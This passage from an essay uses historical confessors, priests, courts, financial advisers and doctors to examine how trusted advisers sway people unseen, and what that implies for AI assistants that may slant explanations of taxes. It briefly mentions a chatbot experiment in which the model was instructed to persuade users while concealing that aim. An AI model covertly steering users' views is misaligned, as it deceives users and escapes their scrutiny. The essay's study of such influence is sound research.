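
Only the emperor could hear what Lamormaini said in the confessional. Courtiers could still oppose him, because the emperor's decisions were public and Lamormaini argued for the same policies outside the confessional. They also had a strong motive to watch him, since they were competing for the emperor's attention.

Rivals did not always protect the ruler's interests, though, since jealous ministers could drive out a good adviser as easily as a bad one. In France, Louis XIII's confessor, Nicholas Caussin, came to believe that the policies of Cardinal Richelieu, the king's chief minister, were disrupting peace efforts and heavily burdening the poor. He tried to unseat Richelieu, and within a year had lost his post and gone into exile in Brittany.

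Being watched could also make advisers more secretive. When Jesuits in Munich complained in 1629 that people associated Contzen with unpopular taxes, Vitelleschi suggested that Contzen try to keep his advice to Maximilian secret. Vitelleschi also told him to consult other Jesuits before giving an opinion on controversial matters, which was a better safeguard.

The woman with the spreadsheet has no equivalent of rival courtiers to notice her assistant's influence. Competing companies don't see its answers, and her opinion of a tax doesn't appear in any edict. A friend might notice if she changed her mind completely, but not if her opinion shifted by a point or two.

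Independent audits like Princeton's are the nearest substitute, but an audit can reveal a pattern across many people without showing whether it affected any one of them. The user would still need a second opinion on her own question, preferably one her assistant hadn't summarised.

### Priests for and against the Nazis

Parish priests had far less influence over policy than royal confessors, but they advised millions of voters. Before Hitler took power, Germany's Catholic bishops forbade believers to join the Nazi party or vote for it, and threatened those who disobeyed with excommunication, or exclusion from the sacraments.

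Catholic areas differed from Protestant ones in more than religion. To isolate religion's effect on the Nazi vote, Spenkuch and Tillmann (2014), in *Elite Influence?*, used the treaty of 1555, which let each ruler decide the religion of his territory. Those decisions still largely determined where Catholics lived in 1932 but had much less to do with voters' jobs or incomes. The paper estimates that Catholics were about 28 percentage points less likely than Protestants to vote Nazi in November 1932, when the party won 33.1% overall.

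Places where the local priest disagreed with his bishops give better evidence of priests' influence than the overall difference between Catholics and Protestants, which priests may not have caused. Spencer (2020), in *Article Note*, explains that the researchers looked at every community within ten miles of any of 138 pro-Nazi priests listed by a historian. In those communities, the gap between Catholic and Protestant support for the Nazis was 32% to 41% smaller. For a gap of 28 points, that is a reduction of roughly 9 to 11 points.

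Pro-Nazi priests may have lived among Catholics who already liked the party, so the priests may not have caused all of this difference. But other findings also point to the Church. The gap was larger in the countryside, where the clergy probably had more influence. It did not depend on how Catholic a district was, as it might have if people were mainly copying their neighbours, and differences in churchgoing didn't explain it.

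The same priests warned just as strongly against the Communists, yet Catholics were as likely as Protestants to vote Communist. Spenkuch and Tillmann think this is because the Church was steering voters towards the Centre Party, a Catholic party with moderately conservative policies. A Catholic tempted by the Nazis could accept the Centre Party as second best, but it was too far from what a Catholic who favoured the Communists wanted. If they are right, even trusted advisers who backed their advice with threats had trouble persuading people to choose something far from their own views.

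In March 1933 the Catholic bishops dropped their opposition to Hitler. On several indirect measures of Nazi sympathy and antisemitism, the difference between Catholics and Protestants then reversed. The clergy's influence had worked against Nazi propaganda, but afterward it seems to have helped the Nazi state.

Individual clergy still opposed the regime. In 1941 Clemens von Galen, the bishop of Münster, preached against the state's secret killing of disabled people, and copies of his sermons spread across Germany. Hitler officially halted the programme that August, though the killing continued less visibly. *The legacy of church–state conflict* (2022) found that Bavarian communities whose priests the Nazis had repressed were more likely to vote for Christian Democrats after the war. The repression may have strengthened loyalty to the Church, or the Nazis may have targeted priests where that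 loyalty was already strong.

### A priest on the radio

Father Charles Coughlin, a parish priest near Detroit, began broadcasting in 1926, mostly on religious subjects. In the 1930s he turned to politics. He first supported President Franklin Roosevelt and then attacked him, and his broadcasts became increasingly antisemitic. *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021) reports that he had about 30 million weekly listeners.

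Listeners chose to tune in, so comparing them with other Americans would not show the programme's effect. Like Adena and colleagues in their study of German radio, Wang used differences in signal strength, here caused by hills and other terrain. In the 1936 election, one standard deviation more exposure cut Roosevelt's vote share by about two percentage points, or about 4% of its average. In the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Wang estimated that Coughlin had persuaded about 28% of his listeners to vote against Roosevelt, compared with 11% for Fox News in an earlier study.

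Roosevelt still won easily, and the candidate Coughlin endorsed got less than 2% of the vote. Like the German clergy, Coughlin seems to have been much better at turning people against one option than at getting them to choose a distant alternative.

His effect was larger among Catholics, who had more reason to trust a priest, though they may also have listened more. It also lasted after his broadcasts ended, whereas most of the effect of a single conversation with a chatbot fades. He had spoken to his audience every week for years, so his case is a better guide to long reliance on an assistant than any experiment so far.

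Coughlin went off the air in 1940 after broadcasters had made it harder for controversial speakers to buy time, not because his listeners had lost interest. The Mirror News' *A Look Back at the History of Father Coughlin* recounts that in 1942 his archbishop ordered him to stop everything except his parish work, and he obeyed. Both the broadcasters and the archbishop could hear what he was telling people by turning on a radio.

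### When a sermon can overturn an election

British election law treats some religious influence over voters as an offence, called undue spiritual influence. A priest may recommend a candidate, but he may not threaten to refuse the sacraments to anyone who votes for someone else.

The best-known case came from County Galway in 1872. John Philip Nolan, whom the Catholic clergy supported, beat William Le Poer Trench by 2,823 votes to 658. Trench's side challenged the result. The judge, William Keogh, himself a Catholic, found that priests had intimidated voters. He unseated Nolan, and the seat went to Trench. Crowds burned Keogh in effigy, and prosecutors later failed to convict any of the clergy.

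Voters in that election had to declare their choice in public, so a priest could find out who had ignored him. Parliament introduced the secret ballot a few months later. Nolan won a seat for the county again in 1874, which suggests that many of his supporters had wanted him anyway. A large majority for a priest's candidate is therefore weak evidence of how many votes the priest changed.

The offence of undue spiritual influence had almost disappeared from the courts by 2015, when the election judge Richard Mawrey overturned Lutfur Rahman's 2014 election as mayor of Tower Hamlets in London. Mawrey found several kinds of wrongdoing, including bribery and false statements about an opponent. He also found undue spiritual influence in a letter signed by 101 imams and other Muslim figures, which a Bengali-language newspaper published six days before the vote. In his view, the letter told Muslims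 that they had a religious duty to support Rahman.

Mawrey did not need proof that the letter had changed anyone's vote, because the law concerned what the influencer did and why. Critics objected that he had treated devout Muslims as less able than other voters to make up their own minds. Rahman, who denied wrongdoing, won the mayoralty again in 2022. That year, Parliament rewrote the offence in plainer terms but kept undue spiritual pressure in it.

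In both cases, opponents could point to public acts, such as a speech from the altar or a letter in a newspaper. The offence would be much harder to prove if the same advice had reached each voter privately, in different words. The offence also depends on pressure or threats, and a one-sided explanation of a tax contains neither, even if it changes many votes.

### When trust shifts the burden of proof

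Courts have developed another way of dealing with influence that leaves few traces. Under the English doctrine of *undue influence*, they can set aside a gift or contract if one person abused another's trust or dependence. The person bringing the claim can prove directly that this happened, but she often can't, because nobody else was in the room. The law therefore allows her to proceed as follows:

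1. She shows that she trusted the other person with her affairs. For some relationships, such as doctor and patient or religious adviser and follower, the court takes the influence for granted.
2. She shows that the transaction calls for explanation. A birthday present to a priest does not, but giving him a house does.
3. The other side must now show that she acted of her own free will. If they can't, the court can set the transaction aside.
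4. They can often do so by showing that someone independent had explained the transaction to her first.

*Allcard v Skinner* (1887) shaped much of the doctrine of undue influence. Miss Allcard joined a Protestant sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave railway shares to its head, Miss Skinner. The rules forbade her to seek outside advice without permission. After leaving, she asked for her property back. Nobody had lied to her, and Miss Skinner had not kept the money for herself. The court still held that the gifts were open to challenge, because Miss Allcard had made them under strong influence and without independent advice.

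She lost because she waited about six years after leaving to make her claim. The law doesn't require a person to notice the influence while she is under it, but it expects her to act within a reasonable time once she is free of it. Someone who never stops using an assistant may never be free of its influence.

In *Tate v Williamson* (1866), an Oxford student in debt turned for advice to a man who then bought his estate for about half its value, without mentioning a valuation he had obtained. After the student died at 24, the court cancelled the sale at the request of those handling his affairs. An ordinary buyer may keep quiet about what he knows, but a trusted adviser who buys from the person he is advising must disclose it. A similar rule for AI assistants would treat an assistant's failure to say who pays a tax as more serious than the same omission in an advert.

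The modern rules come from *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), which combined eight cases. In most of them, a wife had offered the family home as security for her husband's business debts. The House of Lords ruled that a bank in this position must make sure a solicitor explains the documents to the wife face to face, without her husband there. Ferdinand's conference of theologians gave less independent advice, since Lamormaini attended and did much of the talking.

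Lord Bingham, one of the judges, thought these precautions would almost eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife, but only reduce the risk that he had pressured her. A wife can fully understand a document and still sign it because she trusts her husband. Similarly, a second opinion could supply the fact missing from an assistant's account of a tax, but the user might still prefer the familiar assistant's account.

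The doctrine of undue influence works because a large gift is hard to hide. In the 1980s an American heiress, Elizabeth Dovydenas, gave $6.5 million to a ministry called The Bible Speaks and changed her will to leave it everything, disinheriting her husband and children. She and her family sued, and a court ruled in her favour. The judge described her as intelligent, but that had not been enough to protect her. If the ministry had changed only her opinion of a tax, a court would have had nothing to return, and her family would have had much less reason to suspect anything.

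### Where the comparison breaks down

Clergy claimed an authority that no AI assistant has. A Catholic who voted Nazi in 1932 risked exclusion from the sacraments and, as he might see it, from heaven, whereas the woman's assistant cannot punish her for opposing a tax. Some of the 28-point gap therefore probably reflects fear, or obedience to a moral ruling, so it is a poor estimate of the effect of trust alone.

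People also knew what their clergy believed. A Catholic could expect a priest to favour the Centre Party, and could tell that one who praised Hitler was contradicting his bishops. An AI assistant has no published position on taxation that users could compare its answers with. Companies publish general principles for their models, but users can't tell from a promise of balance which way a particular answer leans.

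Finally, a priest belonged to an institution that people could see and complain to. Lamormaini's critics wrote to Rome, though Vitelleschi usually defended his confessors. In Coughlin's case, his archbishop eventually silenced him. People complain to AI companies too, but only about faults they have noticed. A parishioner who thought a sermon was one-sided could ask others in the congregation whether they had heard it the same way. The woman with the spreadsheet can't check her impression like that, because she got her advice alone.

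## What doctors and financial advisers show about trusted advice

Patients and investors also take advice in private, and they often can't tell whether it was good even after following it. Economists call such services *credence goods*, because the buyer has to take their quality on trust. Darby and Karni introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973).

They were adding to an older classification, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, illustrate with clothes and wine. A shopper can inspect a coat before paying for it, and a drinker can judge a wine from the first glass. Buyers of a credence good may never find out whether they were served well. New brake shoes work just as well if the old ones were fine, as Winand Emons points out in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, and a patient can recover well from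 losing a healthy appendix. A bad outcome proves little either, since a wisdom tooth that was sound at the last check-up can still start to ache.

In these terms, a spreadsheet formula is like the wine, and an explanation of a tax is a credence good. Doctors and financial advisers are the closest human parallel to an assistant whose users get no feedback on its political advice. People choose them, trust them and go back to them, but seldom learn how good the advice was. However, people tend to worry about experts they pay. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, note that customers still wonder after paying whether they needed the repair. The woman with the spreadsheet gets no bill for the explanation, so she has less reason to wonder about it.

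Competition does not reliably keep sellers of credence goods honest. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) modelled a market in which customers can search for another supplier, and found that some fraud always persists. However, according to *The information paradox in a monopolist's credence goods market* (2021), earlier theorists showed that even a monopolist will treat customers honestly if they can hold him liable for doing too little.

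Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested such conditions on 936 people in a laboratory. Liability made a large difference, but letting sellers build a reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices, but without liability it did not make the market work better overall. This counts against the view that users are safe because they can switch assistants. The problem would also be hard to fix for AI advice. Customers in the experiment who got too little treatment knew it because they still had their problem, whereas someone who gets half an explanation of a tax has no similar sign that the rest is missing.

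### Paying more for an adviser one trusts

Most professional fund managers do worse than the market once investors have paid their fees, yet many people hire them. Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015), in *Money Doctors*, explain this by comparing financial advisers to doctors. Nervous clients want someone to hold their hand, and they will pay for it. The basic model runs roughly as follows:

1. An investor can leave her money in the bank or put some of it into shares, which earn more on average but make her anxious. She will not buy shares without an adviser.
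2. Two advisers offer the same shares. She trusts one of them more, so she feels less anxious investing with him.
3. Each adviser sets a fee, as a percentage of the money he looks after.
4. She chooses the adviser and the amount that give her the best balance between anxiety and what she expects to earn after the fee.

If every client trusted both advisers equally, competition would drive the fee down to cost, which is zero in the model. Otherwise the fee is θ/(1 + θ) × R/2. R is how much more the shares should earn than the bank, and θ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how unequally clients trust the two advisers. If R is 6% a year, this gives:

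| How unequally clients trust the two advisers (θ) | Fee | What the client keeps of the 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 5% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 4.5% |

The fee depends on how much worse clients would feel with the rival adviser, not on how much they trust advisers in general. An AI company may gain the same kind of power over a user who is comfortable with its assistant and uneasy with a competitor's, even if the two assistants are equally good.

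In the model, clients still gain because they would otherwise leave all their money in the bank. Similarly, a slanted assistant may leave someone better informed about the tax if they would otherwise have read nothing about it. This defence of biased advice is weaker for an investor who would have bought a cheap fund that tracks the market on her own, or a voter who would have read two newspapers. Gennaioli and colleagues also count the client's peace of mind as a real benefit, though they accept that her confidence may be misplaced. Two of them, Shleifer and Vishny, disclose that they co-founded a money management firm, in which Vishny still had a stake.

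In this model, trust comes from personal relationships, familiarity, advertising and "schmoozing", not from a good record. The model therefore does not support the idea that advisers must earn trust by being useful before it can give them power over clients.

In the model, a trusted adviser might also profit from leaving a client's mistakes uncorrected. Suppose she expects internet shares to earn 10% more than money in the bank, when the true figure is 5%. The adviser takes a fixed fraction of the extra return she expects, so his fee on each dollar is twice what it would be if she knew the truth. She also invests twice as much. He therefore earns four times as much from her, and would lose three-quarters of that income if he corrected her. A better record might win him new clients later, but this incentive is weak because clients who trust their own advisers are slow to switch.

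A chatbot's maker has less reason to leave users' mistakes uncorrected, because it doesn't earn more when a user is wrong about a tax.

### What advisers told mystery shoppers

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, tested whether financial advisers correct their clients' mistakes. They sent trained actors on more than 250 visits to Boston-area advisers to ask about investing retirement savings. Some actors wanted to buy whatever had recently risen in price, which suits an adviser who earns fees from trading and expensive funds. Others had put their savings into their employer's shares, or already held a sensible mix of cheap index funds, which leaves an adviser less to earn.

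Advisers generally failed to correct clients' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that were profitable for advisers. They encouraged clients to chase returns and recommended actively managed funds, which charge higher fees, even to clients whose low-fee portfolios needed no change. In a 2015 statement, Schoar (*Middle Class Economics Forum*) reported that advisers strongly pushed actively managed funds in half of the sessions and encouraged index funds in only 7.5%. When fees came up, advisers usually played them down.

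A real client could have left any of these meetings satisfied. The researchers could see the pattern because they had written the clients' stories and knew what good advice would have been. *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018), by ideas42, a behavioural research group involved in the study, estimates that such conflicts of interest cost Americans $17 billion a year and lower returns by about 1% on average. A 1% difference is easy to miss in a single year's statement because markets often move by more than that in a week.

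### Advisers who took their own advice

Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, checked whether advisers put their own income first by looking at how Canadian advisers invested their own money. The sample in an earlier draft had 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients, according to CXO Advisory's *Ask for Advisor's Personal Investing Performance?*

Most advisers invested their own money the way they told their clients to. They traded often, chased returns, bought expensive funds and held too few kinds of investment. Their net returns were about as bad as their clients', at −3% a year. They kept these portfolios after they left the industry, which suggests they did not hold them only to make their sales pitch more convincing.

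But in an earlier version of the research, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), Linnainmaa and colleagues reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves. The industry may also attract people who already believe in expensive funds, or teach its advisers to believe in them, so commissions could still be the original cause of these beliefs. Even so, an investigator who searched these advisers' emails for signs of bad faith would mostly have found sincere advice.

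Clients who check whether an adviser means well would make the same mistake. An honest manner, or even proof that he had bought the fund himself, would reassure them without showing whether the fund was a good investment. An AI model's unintended slant is even harder to spot this way, because the model has no savings to compare with its advice.

### When the patient is also a doctor

To estimate medical influence that patients cannot see, researchers have compared ordinary patients with patients who know as much as the doctor. Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, did this for caesarean sections, using birth records from California and Texas. American obstetricians usually earn more from a caesarean than from a vaginal birth, and the operation tends to take less of their time. Medicare, a public insurer, paid them an average of $2,295 for a caesarean and $1,926 for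 a vaginal birth.

In ordinary Californian hospitals, mothers who were physicians had a caesarean rate 2.1 percentage points (about 7%) lower than similar mothers who were not. The gap came entirely from decisions made during labour, not from operations planned in advance. During labour, the guidelines are often vague and the mother has no time to ask another doctor.

Some Californian hospitals belong to an insurer that pays most of its doctors a salary and saves money when they operate less. If the gap in ordinary hospitals reflects doctors' incentives, it should reverse here, and it did. The table compares each group with lay mothers in ordinary hospitals, adjusting for differences in health, age and background.

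| Difference in caesarean rate, in percentage points | Ordinary hospital | Insurer-owned hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Mother is not a physician | (comparison group) | −4.9 |
| Mother is a physician | −2.0 | About −1.5 |

Treatment changed with the hospital's finances for lay mothers, but hardly at all for mothers who were physicians. About 2 in every 100 lay mothers in an ordinary hospital therefore seem to have had an operation they would have avoided if they had been physicians. A mother could not tell from her own recovery whether she was one of them. Even researchers with the full records struggle to say which operations were unnecessary, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study.

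Johnson and Rehavi calculate that physicians' choice of better hospitals or colleagues explains only about a fifth of the gap. In Texas, the difference remained among mothers with the same obstetrician. Physicians were also more likely to have labour induced, so they were not avoiding medical intervention in general. In ordinary hospitals, they and their babies had fewer complications, so their lower rate does not seem to have come with extra risk.

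Professional courtesy is harder to rule out, since obstetricians may take more care over a colleague. But in Texas, physicians in fields close to childbirth or surgery had rates about 4 points below those of mothers who were not doctors, while physicians in other fields were about 1 point below. Courtesy towards any fellow doctor would not produce that difference.

The study did not record what obstetricians recommended or believed. Some may have put money first, and others may have come to believe sincerely in the operation they were used to performing. A physician giving birth could question either kind of colleague because she knew enough to judge the advice. Suspicion would have helped a mother without medical training much less, since she would still have had to guess which recommendation to refuse.

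The same comparison would work for AI assistants. Researchers could give tax economists and other users the same slanted explanations of taxes. If only the other users changed their minds, the difference between the groups would be a rough estimate of the influence those users could not see.

### Admitting a conflict of interest

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah's *The Limits of Transparency* observes that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes making advisers disclose them. An earlier experiment, in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), helped to show how disclosure can go wrong. Students guessed the value of a jar of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. An adviser who had examined the jar closely sent each student a suggestion. Some advisers were paid more if the student's guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

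| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made the students more careful, and they took about $6 off the advisers' suggestions instead of $3. But the advisers, who knew about the disclosure, had raised their suggestions by $4, so the students guessed higher than they would have without it.

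Cain and colleagues tested their two explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Advisers may exaggerate because they expect clients to discount their advice. They may also feel that a client who has had fair warning can look after herself.

The warnings about chatbots worked better, perhaps partly because the chatbot could not react to them as the advisers did. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave it the same instructions whether or not people could read those instructions. An AI company could react as the advisers did. If the law allowed the company to steer answers as long as it told users, as the FTC has proposed, the company might steer them further after publishing the notice.

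Cain and Banker (2020) raise a second doubt in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. In medicine, bias is often unintentional, so a patient who reads about her doctor's links to a drug company still sees the doctor as honest and acts as before. The chatbot in the British experiment had instructions to persuade people and to hide that it was doing so, which is about as clear as evidence of intent can be. A notice about unintended bias would probably have less effect.

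Disclosure can also put pressure on the client. *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), by Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain, reports experiments in which people trusted advice less after the adviser admitted a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow it. Refusing would have looked like accusing the adviser or denying him his reward. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from someone else, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

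On this point the woman is better off than a patient, because she can privately ignore her assistant's view of the tax without offending anyone.

Reputation might make disclosure unnecessary. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy had advisers compete for clients who were judging jars of coins. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make advice worse and may be unnecessary where advisers face competition. But bad advice can only damage an adviser's reputation if someone eventually finds out that it was bad.

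### Safeguards that don't wait for a complaint

Professions have other safeguards, and they differ in how much they ask of the client.

| Safeguard | Evidence that it improves advice | Does the client have to notice a problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Mixed, and sometimes harmful | Yes |
| Licensing | Little on bias | Not for the entry exam, but often for discipline afterwards |
| Duty of loyalty | Fairly good, though the gains are modest | Often, before anyone enforces it |
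| Second opinion on request | Little, as few people ask | Yes |
| Automatic second opinion | Good, from one large trial in hospitals | No |
| Ban on commissions | Some | No |

A licence shows that an adviser has passed an exam, but an adviser who sincerely believes in advice that costs clients money can pass too. Regulators can take the licence away, but many cases start with a complaint. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that 7% of American advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, and 44% of that group were working in the industry again within a year. These figures don't include bad advice that nobody recognised as bad.

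A duty of loyalty requires the adviser to put the client's interests first. In the Boston study, advisers under such a duty gave better and less biased advice than brokers, who at the time only had to recommend something "suitable", a standard that ideas42 calls vague. Better advisers may have chosen the stricter role, so the duty may not explain the whole difference. For stronger evidence, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, used differences between American states' laws to estimate that the duty raised the returns on annuities, a kind of retirement product, by about a quarter of a percentage point. The duty can improve advice before anyone complains if advisers fear a lawsuit, but it gives an adviser who sincerely believes his advice is good no reason to change his mind.

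Germany made advisers explain at the start of a session how they earn their money. According to Schoar, this had no noticeable effect, because advisers can easily bury the fee in other information. Britain went further in 2013 and banned fund companies from paying commission to advisers. Schoar feared that the ban would favour advisers tied to a single fund company, or that payments would return in another form. A 2014 review for the British regulator found that sales had shifted away from products that used to pay high commissions, so the ban seems to have removed some of the bias. Alpha Architect, an investment firm with its own products to sell, points out that neither duties of loyalty nor bans have ended costly advice. One reason may be that advisers believe in what they recommend, as the Canadian advisers who kept their expensive funds after retiring seem to have done.

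A second opinion can catch a sincere mistake, provided the second adviser doesn't share it. Patients and investors rarely ask for one, because it takes time and money and may insult the first adviser, so some hospitals have made it automatic. In a trial published in *The Lancet* in 2004, Fernando Althabe and colleagues randomly assigned 34 hospitals in five Latin American countries to two groups. In one group, doctors had to consult a second doctor before any non-emergency caesarean. The caesarean rate there fell by about 7% relative to the other hospitals, mostly because fewer operations were decided on during labour. The true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to 14%, but the estimate is close to the gap in caesarean rates between physicians and other mothers in California. Mothers did not have to doubt their doctor's advice to get the second opinion, and they were about as satisfied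 with their care in both groups.

In *AI and Trust*, Schneier notes that doctors and lawyers owe their clients special duties because their work requires intimate access, and argues that those who handle people's data through AI assistants should owe similar duties. Lina Khan and David Pozen had objected to an earlier version of this idea, for social media companies, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that such a company already owes loyalty to its shareholders, who profit when it acts against its users. Doctors have financial interests too, but a doctor who breaches her duty by performing an unnecessary caesarean leaves a scar and a hospital record. Disloyalty in an assistant's explanation of a tax would be harder to establish, because a court would first need to know what a loyal explanation would have included.
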